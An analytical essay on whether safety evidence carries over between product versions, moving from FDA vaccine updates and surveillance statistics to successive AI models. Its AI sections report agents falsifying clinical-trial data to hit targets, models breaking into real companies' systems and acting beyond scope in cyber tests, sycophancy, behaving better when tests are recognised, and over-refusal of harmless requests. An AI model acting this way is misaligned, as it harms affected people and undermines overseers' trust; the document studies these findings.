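Pink Sheet's *COVID Mutants* reported that the FDA first considered a stricter process for COVID-19 vaccines, with antibody studies in people for each update, but the agency departed from that plan with the first update it authorised. On 28 June 2022, its advisers voted 19–2 to add a component against Omicron, then the dominant variant. Manufacturers had tested boosters based on BA.1, an early form of Omicron, but BA.4 and BA.5 had since displaced it. Two days after the vote, the FDA asked for a bivalent (two-strain) booster against the original virus and BA.4/BA.5, whose spike proteins are identical. Pink Sheet's *COVID Vaccine Strain Changes Could Be Made By US FDA* notes that this choice made clinical data highly unlikely before the autumn, although the agency had said such data would be necessary.

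Pfizer applied on 22 August, and the FDA's reviewers recommended authorisation nine days later. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2022), they had no clinical data on the BA.4/BA.5 booster and combined evidence from three other sources:

| Source | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| 305 people given the BA.1 booster and 305 given the original vaccine, all over 55 | Antibody responses and common side effects |
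| Trials of the original vaccine and over 356 million US doses | Protection against disease, rare side effects, and experience in younger people |
| Mice given the BA.4/BA.5 booster | Antibody responses to the new component |

This required several extrapolations. The FDA authorised the booster from age 12, though everyone in the BA.1 trial was over 55. It also allowed vaccination two months after the previous dose, while participants given the BA.1 booster had waited at least 4.7 months. The legal standard was lower than for full approval, since an emergency authorisation requires only that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

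### Antibodies in place of disease

Immunobridging means accepting a comparison of antibody levels instead of a trial that counts how many people fall ill. For the bivalent boosters, the FDA wanted higher antibody levels against Omicron than the original vaccine produced. The share of people with a substantial rise in those antibodies also could not be lower than with the original vaccine by more than an agreed margin. Against the original virus, the booster had to match the original vaccine on both measures.

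Antibody levels vary widely between people, so analysts compare geometric means, which are averages taken on a log scale. Against BA.1, the BA.1 booster's geometric mean was 1.56 times the original vaccine's, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 2.08. The booster passed because the lower end was above 1. Against the original virus, the ratio was 0.99 (0.82 to 1.20), and the lower end only had to be above 0.67. These results show that adding an Omicron component improved the antibody response to BA.1 without weakening the response to the original virus, but they don't show how many more infections the new booster would prevent.

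Human data on the BA.4/BA.5 booster came a few months later and were mixed. Pfizer reported that in people over 55, the booster produced about four times the antibody level against BA.4/BA.5 that the original vaccine did. Two small academic studies, from Columbia and Harvard, found little or no advantage. The mouse results were probably right about the direction of the effect, but they couldn't establish how large the benefit would be in people.

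For influenza vaccines, antibody results have a better record of predicting protection. The FDA accepts antibodies that stop the virus from clumping red blood cells as reasonably likely to predict benefit, and approves some vaccines on that basis, on the condition that a later trial tests whether they prevent disease. It approved five this way between 2005 and 2015. By early 2016, according to Weir and Gruber, later studies had confirmed the benefit of four. The FDA had approved the fifth, Fluad, only in 2015.

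The FDA combined both kinds of evidence for Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, approved in August 2026. Consultant360's *FDA Approval* (2026) reports that a trial enrolling 40,805 adults supported the approval for ages 50 to 64. For people aged 65 and over, the FDA relied on antibody responses in a trial of 2,992 adults, and a confirmatory trial must follow. Using mRNA technology for influenza was a much larger change than updating the strain, even though Moderna had years of experience with mRNA COVID-19 vaccines.

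### Single-strain updates and the FDA's changed requirements

From autumn 2023, COVID-19 vaccines no longer included the original strain. They contained a single newer strain, which manufacturers updated each year. In May 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, the new head of its vaccine centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that antibody data would be enough to approve vaccines for people aged 65 and over or at high risk. For healthy younger people, they wanted randomised trials that measured disease. The approvals that August covered only the older and high-risk groups.

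Prasad (2025), in *Center Director Decisional Memo*, criticised the earlier antibody studies as small, lacking a properly planned hypothesis, and mainly a "nominal justification" for changing strains. He demanded studies five to ten times larger in the people who would actually receive the vaccine. He also wanted placebo-controlled trials to show what antibody level, if any, protects against COVID-19. His criticism of immunobridging is fair, because a higher antibody level is useful evidence only if it means better protection. Observational studies don't supply the missing evidence. The FDA's *Selection of the 2026–2027 Formula for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026) cites an estimate that the 2025–26 Pfizer vaccine reduced emergency and urgent care visits by 57%, but that estimate doesn't compare the vaccine with the formula it replaced.

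The new studies were post-approval commitments, so they didn't delay the next update. On 28 May 2026, the FDA's advisers recommended XFG, a strain descended from the same family as the previous one. They reviewed human data on the existing vaccines and animal data on the new candidates, according to the FDA's *COVID-19 Vaccines (2026-2027 Formula) for Use in the United States* (2026). The FDA approved Pfizer's XFG vaccine on 27 August. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech (2026), says the approval was based on accumulated evidence from earlier versions, and on manufacturing data and non-clinical tests of the new one.

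On the same day, the FDA (2026) approved the XFG version of mNEXSPIKE, one of Moderna's two COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna must study its safety and antibody responses in people, but the study will not start until 16 November, 81 days after approval. Interim results are due in late March 2027, when most of the winter will be over.

The FDA also released Moderna from a commitment to run a placebo-controlled safety trial in adults aged 50 to 64 without high-risk conditions. It cited "operational and feasibility challenges" and accepted two studies instead. Moderna will study where the vaccine's spike protein goes in the body and how long it lasts, and will search its existing trial data for groups of symptoms that some researchers attribute to vaccination. Neither study can compare randomly chosen vaccinated and unvaccinated people, as the cancelled trial would have. For the 2026–27 season, COVID-19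 updates therefore follow much the same route as influenza updates, but for a narrower group and with more studies after approval.

The COVID-19 virus has no subtypes to separate a strain change from a new vaccine. The XFG variant differs modestly from recent vaccine strains. BA.3.2, which reached about 30% of cases in some European countries, has more than 70 changes in its spike protein compared with XFG's family, and antibodies from earlier vaccines and infections recognise it poorly. If the FDA wanted a BA.3.2 vaccine, it would have to decide how much of the evidence from earlier vaccines still applied.

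### Why safety evidence should carry over better

Effectiveness depends on how well the vaccine matches next winter's virus, which the manufacturer can't control. Weir and Gruber put the effectiveness of influenza vaccines at about 60% when the match is good and substantially lower when it is poor. Most known side effects depend more on things that stay the same, such as the dose, the ingredients and the body's general response to vaccination. The FDA considered the original COVID-19 vaccine's safety record relevant to the bivalent booster because Pfizer made both by the same process. In a hierarchical model, this means assuming a small between-version spread for safety and a larger one for effectiveness.

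Warnings also carry over between versions. Pfizer's XFG vaccine has a warning about myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), which earlier versions caused most often in males aged 12 to 24. The BA.1 trial in people over 55 could not have detected this risk.

A new strain changes what the immune system learns to attack, so the safety record of earlier versions may be a poor guide to harms caused by the immune response.

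#### Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976

In early 1976, a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the US government prepared for a pandemic. Manufacturers used their usual methods to make a vaccine against the virus in eggs, and researchers tested it on several thousand volunteers. Vaccination began on 1 October. By mid-December about 45 million people had received the vaccine, but doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the expected pandemic did not occur.

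Schonberger and colleagues (1979) asked neurologists and health departments nationwide for cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. They found 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, of whom 532 had received the vaccine beforehand. They estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, mostly within five weeks. Critics suspected that publicity had made doctors more likely to diagnose and report the syndrome in vaccinated patients. Safranek and colleagues (1991) therefore had neurologists re-examine the records from Michigan and Minnesota. Vaccinated adults had about seven times the usual risk in the first six weeks, which amounted to 8.6 extra cases per million.

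Later influenza vaccines have carried a much smaller risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, if any, than the 1976 swine flu vaccine. A study of the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons found about one extra case per million people vaccinated, and a pooled analysis of the 2009 pandemic vaccine in the United States found 1.6 per million. Nobody has established why the 1976 vaccine's risk was higher. Requiring a trial for the strain change probably wouldn't have revealed it, because a trial of 5,000 people would have had only about a 5% chance of including even one extra case.

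These figures suggest that the risk usually varies little between influenza vaccines, but that one version can be far outside the normal range, as the Sprint Fidelis was among defibrillator leads. A robust mixture prior, or another model that allows for outliers, fits this history better than a model that assumes a single small spread between versions.

#### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

About 30 million people in Europe received Pandemrix, GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine against the 2009 pandemic influenza virus. European regulators had approved a prototype based on the H5N1 strain in 2008, after trials in several thousand adults, and in September 2009 they let the company replace that strain with the pandemic one. Nothing else changed, but hardly anyone outside trials had received the prototype. Pandemrix differed more from ordinary seasonal vaccines. Besides the new strain, it had less viral protein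 per dose and contained AS03, an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response).

In August 2010, Swedish and Finnish authorities reported an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep. Nohynek and colleagues (2012) linked hospital records to vaccination records for Finns aged 4 to 19. The vaccinated had 9.0 cases per 100,000 person-years, about 13 times the rate of 0.7 in the unvaccinated. This was roughly one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated in that age group. The main analysis stopped in mid-August 2010, before news reports could prompt parents and doctors to look for narcolepsy in vaccinated children. A later English study also found a large increase.

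The adjuvant alone can't explain the narcolepsy cases. A Canadian vaccine with the same adjuvant but a differently prepared viral protein was followed by only about one extra case per million doses in Quebec. Most patients carry a particular immune gene, and narcolepsy also became more common in China after the 2009 pandemic, mainly in unvaccinated people. The harm may therefore have required a combination of the virus's proteins, the way the company prepared them, a strong immune response and a susceptible patient.

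A trial of the final vaccine in 5,000 children would have had only a 27% chance of including one extra case, and doctors might have taken months to diagnose it. A more avoidable mistake would be to treat the prototype's approval as a long safety record. Approval based on earlier evidence is only as reliable as the experience with the earlier version, which in this case came almost entirely from trials in adults.

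#### Seizures after an ordinary update

Unlike these cases, the 2010 vaccine that CSL made for Australia was a routine seasonal update. That April, Australian authorities suspended influenza vaccination of healthy children under five after reports of seizures brought on by fever. CSL's vaccine caused several seizures per 1,000 doses in young children, while other companies' vaccines against the same strains showed no such problem.

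CSL later traced the reactions to its production process. The process hadn't changed, but it broke up some of the new strains less completely and left more viral fragments in the vaccine. An AI developer that keeps its training recipe but changes the data could run into the same problem. At a rate of five seizures per 1,000 doses, a trial in 300 young children would have had about a 78% chance of producing at least one, and high fevers would have shown up sooner. Small trials of an update are therefore worth running if they include the people most likely to react.

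### Rapid cycle analysis

The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with large healthcare organisations that hold vaccination and medical records for millions of people. Since the mid-2000s, its researchers have used rapid cycle analysis to check for a short list of possible harms, usually every week, while people are still being vaccinated.

Checking every week creates a statistical problem, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. A common solution, which Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) developed, compares the *N* cases observed with the *E* cases expected by calculating

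$$\text{LLR} = N \ln\frac{N}{E} - (N - E)$$

whenever *N* is larger than *E*. LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an increased risk explains the count than the usual risk does. Researchers set a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole surveillance period at 5%. If they plan to continue until they would expect 10 cases, the threshold is about 3.5.

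Applied to the 1976 vaccine, this method would have been fast. Safranek and colleagues' figures imply about 1.4 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million adults in six weeks without the vaccine, and 10 with it. After 400,000 doses, researchers would expect 0.56 cases and on average see 4:

$$4 \ln\frac{4}{0.56} - (4 - 0.56) \approx 4.4$$

That is above the threshold. At the programme's average pace, a system covering 3% of the population would have reached 400,000 doses in just over three weeks. Symptoms and records would have taken some weeks longer to appear, so the system might not have been much faster than the doctors' reports. But it would have provided a comparison with the expected rate straight away.

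In the 2010–11 season, Datalink monitoring detected a signal for fever-related seizures in young children after influenza vaccination. Tse and colleagues (2012) confirmed it by studying the cases in more detail. At 16 months, the age of highest risk, influenza vaccine alone caused about 12.5 extra seizures per 100,000 doses. When children received a pneumococcal vaccine on the same day, the figure was about 45. That pneumococcal vaccine was introduced only in 2010, so the influenza vaccine was not the only thing that had changed.

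A signal for the Pfizer bivalent booster had a different outcome. In January 2023, the CDC and FDA announced a possible increase in strokes caused by blocked arteries in people aged 65 and over. The Datalink had recorded 130 such strokes in the three weeks after about 550,000 doses, a rate 47% higher than in the following three weeks. Other databases showed no increase, and the difference could have come from an unusually low number of strokes in the comparison weeks. FDA researchers examined 11,001 strokes among Medicare patients and reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that neither bivalent vaccine raised the risk overall. But they found a small increase in some groups who had received a strong influenza vaccine on the same day, so a minor effect remains possible.

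Rapid cycle analysis can also miss a real harm if researchers choose the wrong group or period. Klein and colleagues (2021) monitored 23 outcomes after 11.8 million doses of the original mRNA vaccines. They required a one-sided *p*-value below 0.0048 for a signal, and no outcome met that threshold over all ages and the full three weeks. But when they looked only at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week, myocarditis was about ten times as common as in the comparison group, or 6.3 extra cases per million doses. Including other ages and later days had diluted this risk in the wider analysis.

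Narcolepsy would have been even harder to detect, because researchers didn't expect it and doctors often diagnose it months after the first symptoms. Slower studies can look for such effects, but the vaccine version they examine may be replaced before they finish, a problem shared by safety research on frequently replaced AI models. The FDA approved Pfizer's 2025–26 COVID-19 vaccine in August 2025. The EMA's *Non-Interventional Postmarketing Safety Study of the COMIRNATY 2025-2026 Formula (LP.8.1)* (2026), a study register entry from February 2026, still listed the US study as ongoing in March. Five months later, the XFG version replaced that vaccine.

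## How closely successive AI models resemble each other in safety

The maker of a vaccine or heart valve can usually say which outcomes a change might affect, but an AI developer that retrains a model often can't. Running the same test on two versions is the most direct way to find out how alike they are.

### Nine model families on the same 40 scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called ODCV-Bench. In each of its 40 scenarios, an AI agent works in a simulated computer system towards a performance target that conflicts with the rules in its instructions. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The model MiniMax M2.7 claimed that the laboratory results of 25 other patients were data entry errors and overwrote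 them.

Every scenario comes in two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only says the target matters, so each model has up to 80 runs. Four AI models judged each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as misconduct. Scores that a model gave its own runs were excluded. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was misconduct, but no human checked the scores.

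A revised edition compares nine recent models with predecessors released in 2025. The last column below is the logarithm of the ratio of the new rate to the old one, calculated from the published rates.

| Family | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | 0.45 |
| GPT 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | 1.21 |
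| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | – |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | −0.19 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | −0.17 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | −0.21 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | −0.24 |

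Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Only the increases for Grok and GPT have intervals that clearly exclude zero. Forty scenarios are too few to tell whether the rate of misconduct changed in the other families, although its average severity fell by more than chance would explain in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

A model family's misconduct rate in 2025 helps predict its later rate. Across the nine families, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.8, or 0.6 without Claude Opus. But anyone who used GPT-5.1's rate to estimate GPT-5.5's would have been wrong by a factor of more than three.

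### The spread these results imply

If the true log rates of two versions are independent draws from a distribution with spread τ, the difference between them has a variance of 2τ². The observed log ratio *d* also contains sampling noise, with variance *v*. Averaging over the families and subtracting the noise gives an estimate of τ:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\overline{d^2} - \overline{v}}{2} = \frac{0.231 - 0.058}{2} = 0.087 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\tau \approx 0.29$$

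The noise is estimated from the published intervals. Grok's interval is 23.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. Grok's change of 22.8 points is 0.45 on the log scale, so 6 points is about 0.12, and *v*, its square, is 0.014. The calculation excludes Claude Opus because its new rate is zero.

The estimate of 0.29 is close to the 0.3 assumed in the running example partly by luck. The GPT pair supplies about four-fifths of the total squared difference. Without it the estimate falls to 0.09, though leaving out a family because it changed a lot would defeat the purpose of measuring change. A likelihood calculation, which gives imprecise pairs less weight, puts τ at about 0.18, with a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.42. Unlimited old data could be worth at most about 6 events if τ is at the top of that range, and 200 if it is at the bottom. Using log odds, which account for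 the fact that a rate can't exceed 100%, raises the first estimate from 0.29 to 0.38.

Some of these pairs skip a release (e.g. Claude Opus 4.6 came between 4.5 and 4.7), so consecutive releases may differ less than the table suggests. Li and colleagues also warn that the benchmark can't estimate failure rates in real deployments. Nearly half of the scenarios concern healthcare or clinical trials, and every model ran in the same agent software with its randomness turned off.

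A larger survey suggests a wider spread. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Claude models broke medical ethics in 13.5% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points between models. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a rough τ of 0.44 for Claude, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.57 for GPT. These values cover small and large models from several generations, so they probably overstate the difference between a model and its direct successor. A prior for τ centred near 0.3, with substantial probability on values up to about 0.6, would fit both studies.

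### Lineages that worsen and recover

Comparing two versions can't show whether safety changes steadily across a series of models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, using an automated search for prompts that draw out harmful replies. The search succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. With only three searches per model, the differences aren't statistically significant, although every search on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. A second AI judge confirmed only 74% of the replies it re-examined as harmful.

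Mitra then replayed the prompts found on one generation against the others, and they rarely worked. Prompts found on Gemma 3 succeeded against Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, about a fifth of the rate for a fresh search. A developer that retests each new version only with prompts that beat the old one will tend to see an improvement, even if the new version is no safer overall.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar dip in the security of code that models write. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap between code that works and code that is also secure widened in the middle versions and then narrowed. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed this pattern, which appeared when each model had 50 attempts but not when it had one.

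The safety ranking of model families seems steadier than their rates of successful attacks. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had people rate replies to the same 726 adversarial prompts from four models and later from their successors. Claude was the safest family both times and Mistral's Pixtral the most vulnerable. Successful attacks became more common for Claude and GPT and less common for Pixtral. The size of these changes is unclear because the changes the researchers report don't match their own rates for each model. They report a rise of 8 points for GPT, but their separate figures go from about 5% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5. A different panel of raters judged the second round, which could shift every family in one direction but would not easily explain shifts in opposite directions.

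### Why related versions might behave alike

Developers rarely build a new version of a model from scratch. They may train it from the same base model (the product of pretraining), reuse the data and methods of post-training (the later training that shapes behaviour), or use an old version to generate and grade training examples for the new one.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that this last route can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same base model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When training had instead made the first model harmful, the copy gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister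 associations.

The transfer generally failed when the two models had different bases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights, did affect each other. The researchers also proved that when two models share a starting point, training one on the other's outputs can't move it further from the other if the training step is small enough, whatever the outputs are about. Whether two versions share a base is therefore one of the most useful facts a developer could disclose to someone deciding how much evidence to borrow from the older version. A shared base is a particular reason to carry harmful findings forward, since a fault in the old version could pass to the new one despite a careful check of the new version's training data.

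In tests, AI models from the same family resemble each other modestly in safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found that rates of refusal and harmful replies varied less within families than between them. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, while harmful replies stayed below 0.12%. The differences between families weren't statistically significant because each family had so few generations, and the researchers say their data can't establish whether the pattern will hold for future generations. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) found that models from the same family tend to do well and badly on the same safety tasks, but two versions with the same strengths and weaknesses can still have very different rates of harm.

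In Nakao and Takemoto's survey, model family explained almost none of the variation in safety among 45 open-weight models after accounting for size and release date. Models in the same family may therefore resemble each other only because they are similar in size and age. The analysis covered only four families, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it held generally, a competitor's model of the same size and release date would predict a new model's safety as well as the developer's previous version would.

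How closely successive models resemble each other may also depend on the developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how models reasoned in cooperation games. Anthropic's models formed a tight cluster across sizes and generations, while OpenAI's were scattered. These weren't safety tests, and *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) calls the existing evidence for clustering by developer narrow. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a τ estimated from one developer's models applies to another's.

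### Kinds of change between versions

New post-training can sharply change a model's behaviour even when the base model stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Months of earlier use under the same model name would not have predicted the new behaviour.

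Fourteen pairs of models in Nakao and Takemoto's survey isolate the effect of further training better, because each consists of a general model and a version of it trained further on medical material. Seven of the medical versions were safer than the originals and seven were not. Google's smaller MedGemma model was less safe than its original, while the larger one was safer. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also found a special variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 more vulnerable than the standard model on several measures. An analyst who knows only that two models share a base therefore can't predict which one is safer.

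The effect of new pretraining is harder to isolate because developers usually change the post-training too. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to process images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disrupted earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also processes images and did best of the four generations. Changes to the training data or post-training could explain Gemma 3's dip equally well, and only Google has the details needed to determine the cause.

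Safeguards outside the weights can behave differently on each model. Nakao and Takemoto added a short reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. This lowered the average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%, but the small MedGemma model then refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. So evidence that a safeguard worked on one version is weak evidence that it will work on the next. None of these studies compared successive versions of the filters that developers run around their commercial models, so they can't be used to estimate how much those filters vary between versions.

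New tools and tasks can matter more than a new model. In two ODCV-Bench scenarios, the agent must analyse experimental data and check it against statistical thresholds. The models committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when the analysis was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. That fifteenfold difference is larger than any change between versions in the table. If customers use a new version for different work, the previous version's record may no longer be relevant, even if the developer changed very little.

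### Outcomes that move separately

Assessing each outcome separately matters as much for AI models as it did for heart valves. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and thousands of users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about emotional difficulties, five times each, and used an automated tool to score the replies out of 10.

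| Outcome | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores didn't change by more than chance, while one of the other two scores rose and the other fell. Averages also don't show how low a score dropped at particular points in a conversation. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The later models are smaller "mini" versions, so the comparison reflects a change in size as well as generation.

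Success rates for different harms also changed separately across Gemma versions. The rate for prompts about cybercrime fell from 83% in Gemma 3 to 2% in Gemma 4. The rate for misinformation rose from 17% in Gemma 2 to 80% in Gemma 3, and was still 53% in Gemma 4. An analyst who pooled all harms into one rate would have missed most of these changes.

Evidence seems to carry over best for a model's general readiness to refuse openly harmful requests, and less well for particular kinds of harm or for misconduct under pressure. None of these comparisons offers evidence about rare, serious harms in ordinary use, because all of them used prompts or situations designed to be difficult, and the smallest had only 70 conversations per model. A τ estimated from such tests is a starting point for rare harms, but it could be too small.

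### Rising capability

Growing capability undermines exchangeability because it gives analysts reason to expect a successor to have lower rates of some harms and higher rates of others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between capability and alignment scores across 19 models, and newer models were generally safer in Nakao and Takemoto's survey. An analyst should therefore expect a more capable successor to do better on many safety tests, but to have higher rates of harms that take skill.

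According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off completed attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If those rates were exact and τ were 0.3, a difference this large would occur in about one in 3,000 pairs of models. Like the Sprint Fidelis case, this supports a prior that allows occasional large jumps.

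To complete an attack, a model must attempt it and succeed. If both models made an attempt in 30% of runs, Sol would need to succeed in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97% to produce the two published rates. Sol's low rate would then reflect a lack of skill and would not be evidence of restraint that a more skilled successor might inherit. Recording attempts separately from successes would make results from older models more useful, because the propensity to attempt an attack is more likely to carry over to a successor than the success rate is.

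Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next model in the line, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A small change in version number, such as from 6 to 6.1, doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. If developers hold back the versions that turn out worst, the released ones will look more alike than the full set they trained. A τ estimated from released versions is then suitable for a new version that has passed the same internal tests, but too small for one that hasn't.

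### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, but these results don't prove that it does. Models have become considerably more capable since the study.

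This is a problem for borrowing because the ability may differ between versions. Suppose an old version does harm in 1% of comparable real situations, recognises 10% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 0.9%. A new version that does harm in 3% of real situations but recognises 70% of tests also has a measured rate of 0.9%:

$$0.90 \times 1\% = 0.30 \times 3\% = 0.9\%$$

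The new version is three times as harmful as the old one, yet their test results match exactly, which would lead a hierarchical model or a robust mixture to borrow more from the old version's data. Running both versions on a new test doesn't solve the problem if they still differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested. Auditing ordinary conversations would avoid most of the problem, but a newly released version has few conversations to audit.

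## Harms that appear in several developers' models

Evidence about one developer's models can also apply to another's. If models from several companies cause the same harm because of something they share, a warning could cover all of them, including a new version with no record of its own. The JAK inhibitors shared a mechanism. AI models might have similar training data or methods, or their developers might use the same supplier. If the supplier's product causes the harm, fixing it would do more good than a warning about the models.

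### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The model's task was to find secret information in a fictional company's network. Its prompt said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

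Irregular also ran the tests behind the other companies' cases. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue. Some of the cases may have come from the same scenario. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) says that one of Irregular's fictional targets happened to share its name with a real website, and both Anthropic and Google describe a case that began with such a coincidence.

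When four developers find the same harm in their models, this is much less surprising if they share a supplier. Suppose that one test environment in ten has an open connection by mistake, and that any model with an open connection will break in somewhere. All four developers would see a break-in about once in 10,000 times if they used separate environments, but once in ten times if they shared one.

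The open connection gave the models an opportunity, but Anthropic's three models responded to it differently. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Google says that Gemini, like the internal research model, stopped in each of its three cases, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

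Two other sets of cases didn't depend on Irregular:

| Where it happened | Developers whose models were involved | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google | A connection was open by mistake |
| Attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI | The models broke out of an isolated environment |
| A test by the UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | The institute had allowed access |

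The UK AI Security Institute's test is the best evidence on whether the behaviour is common to all models, because it gave several models the same challenge. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the test covered seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent took out-of-scope actions against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 across nine runs and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The other five models took none.

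If the institute split its runs evenly, each model had about 17. If all seven models were equally prone to this behaviour, the chance that any one of them would produce at least nine of the ten affected runs would be less than one in 500,000. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, which they may not have been, since some agents left behind accounts and materials that later ones could reuse. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. But 17 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so the test doesn't rule out this behaviour in the other five models.

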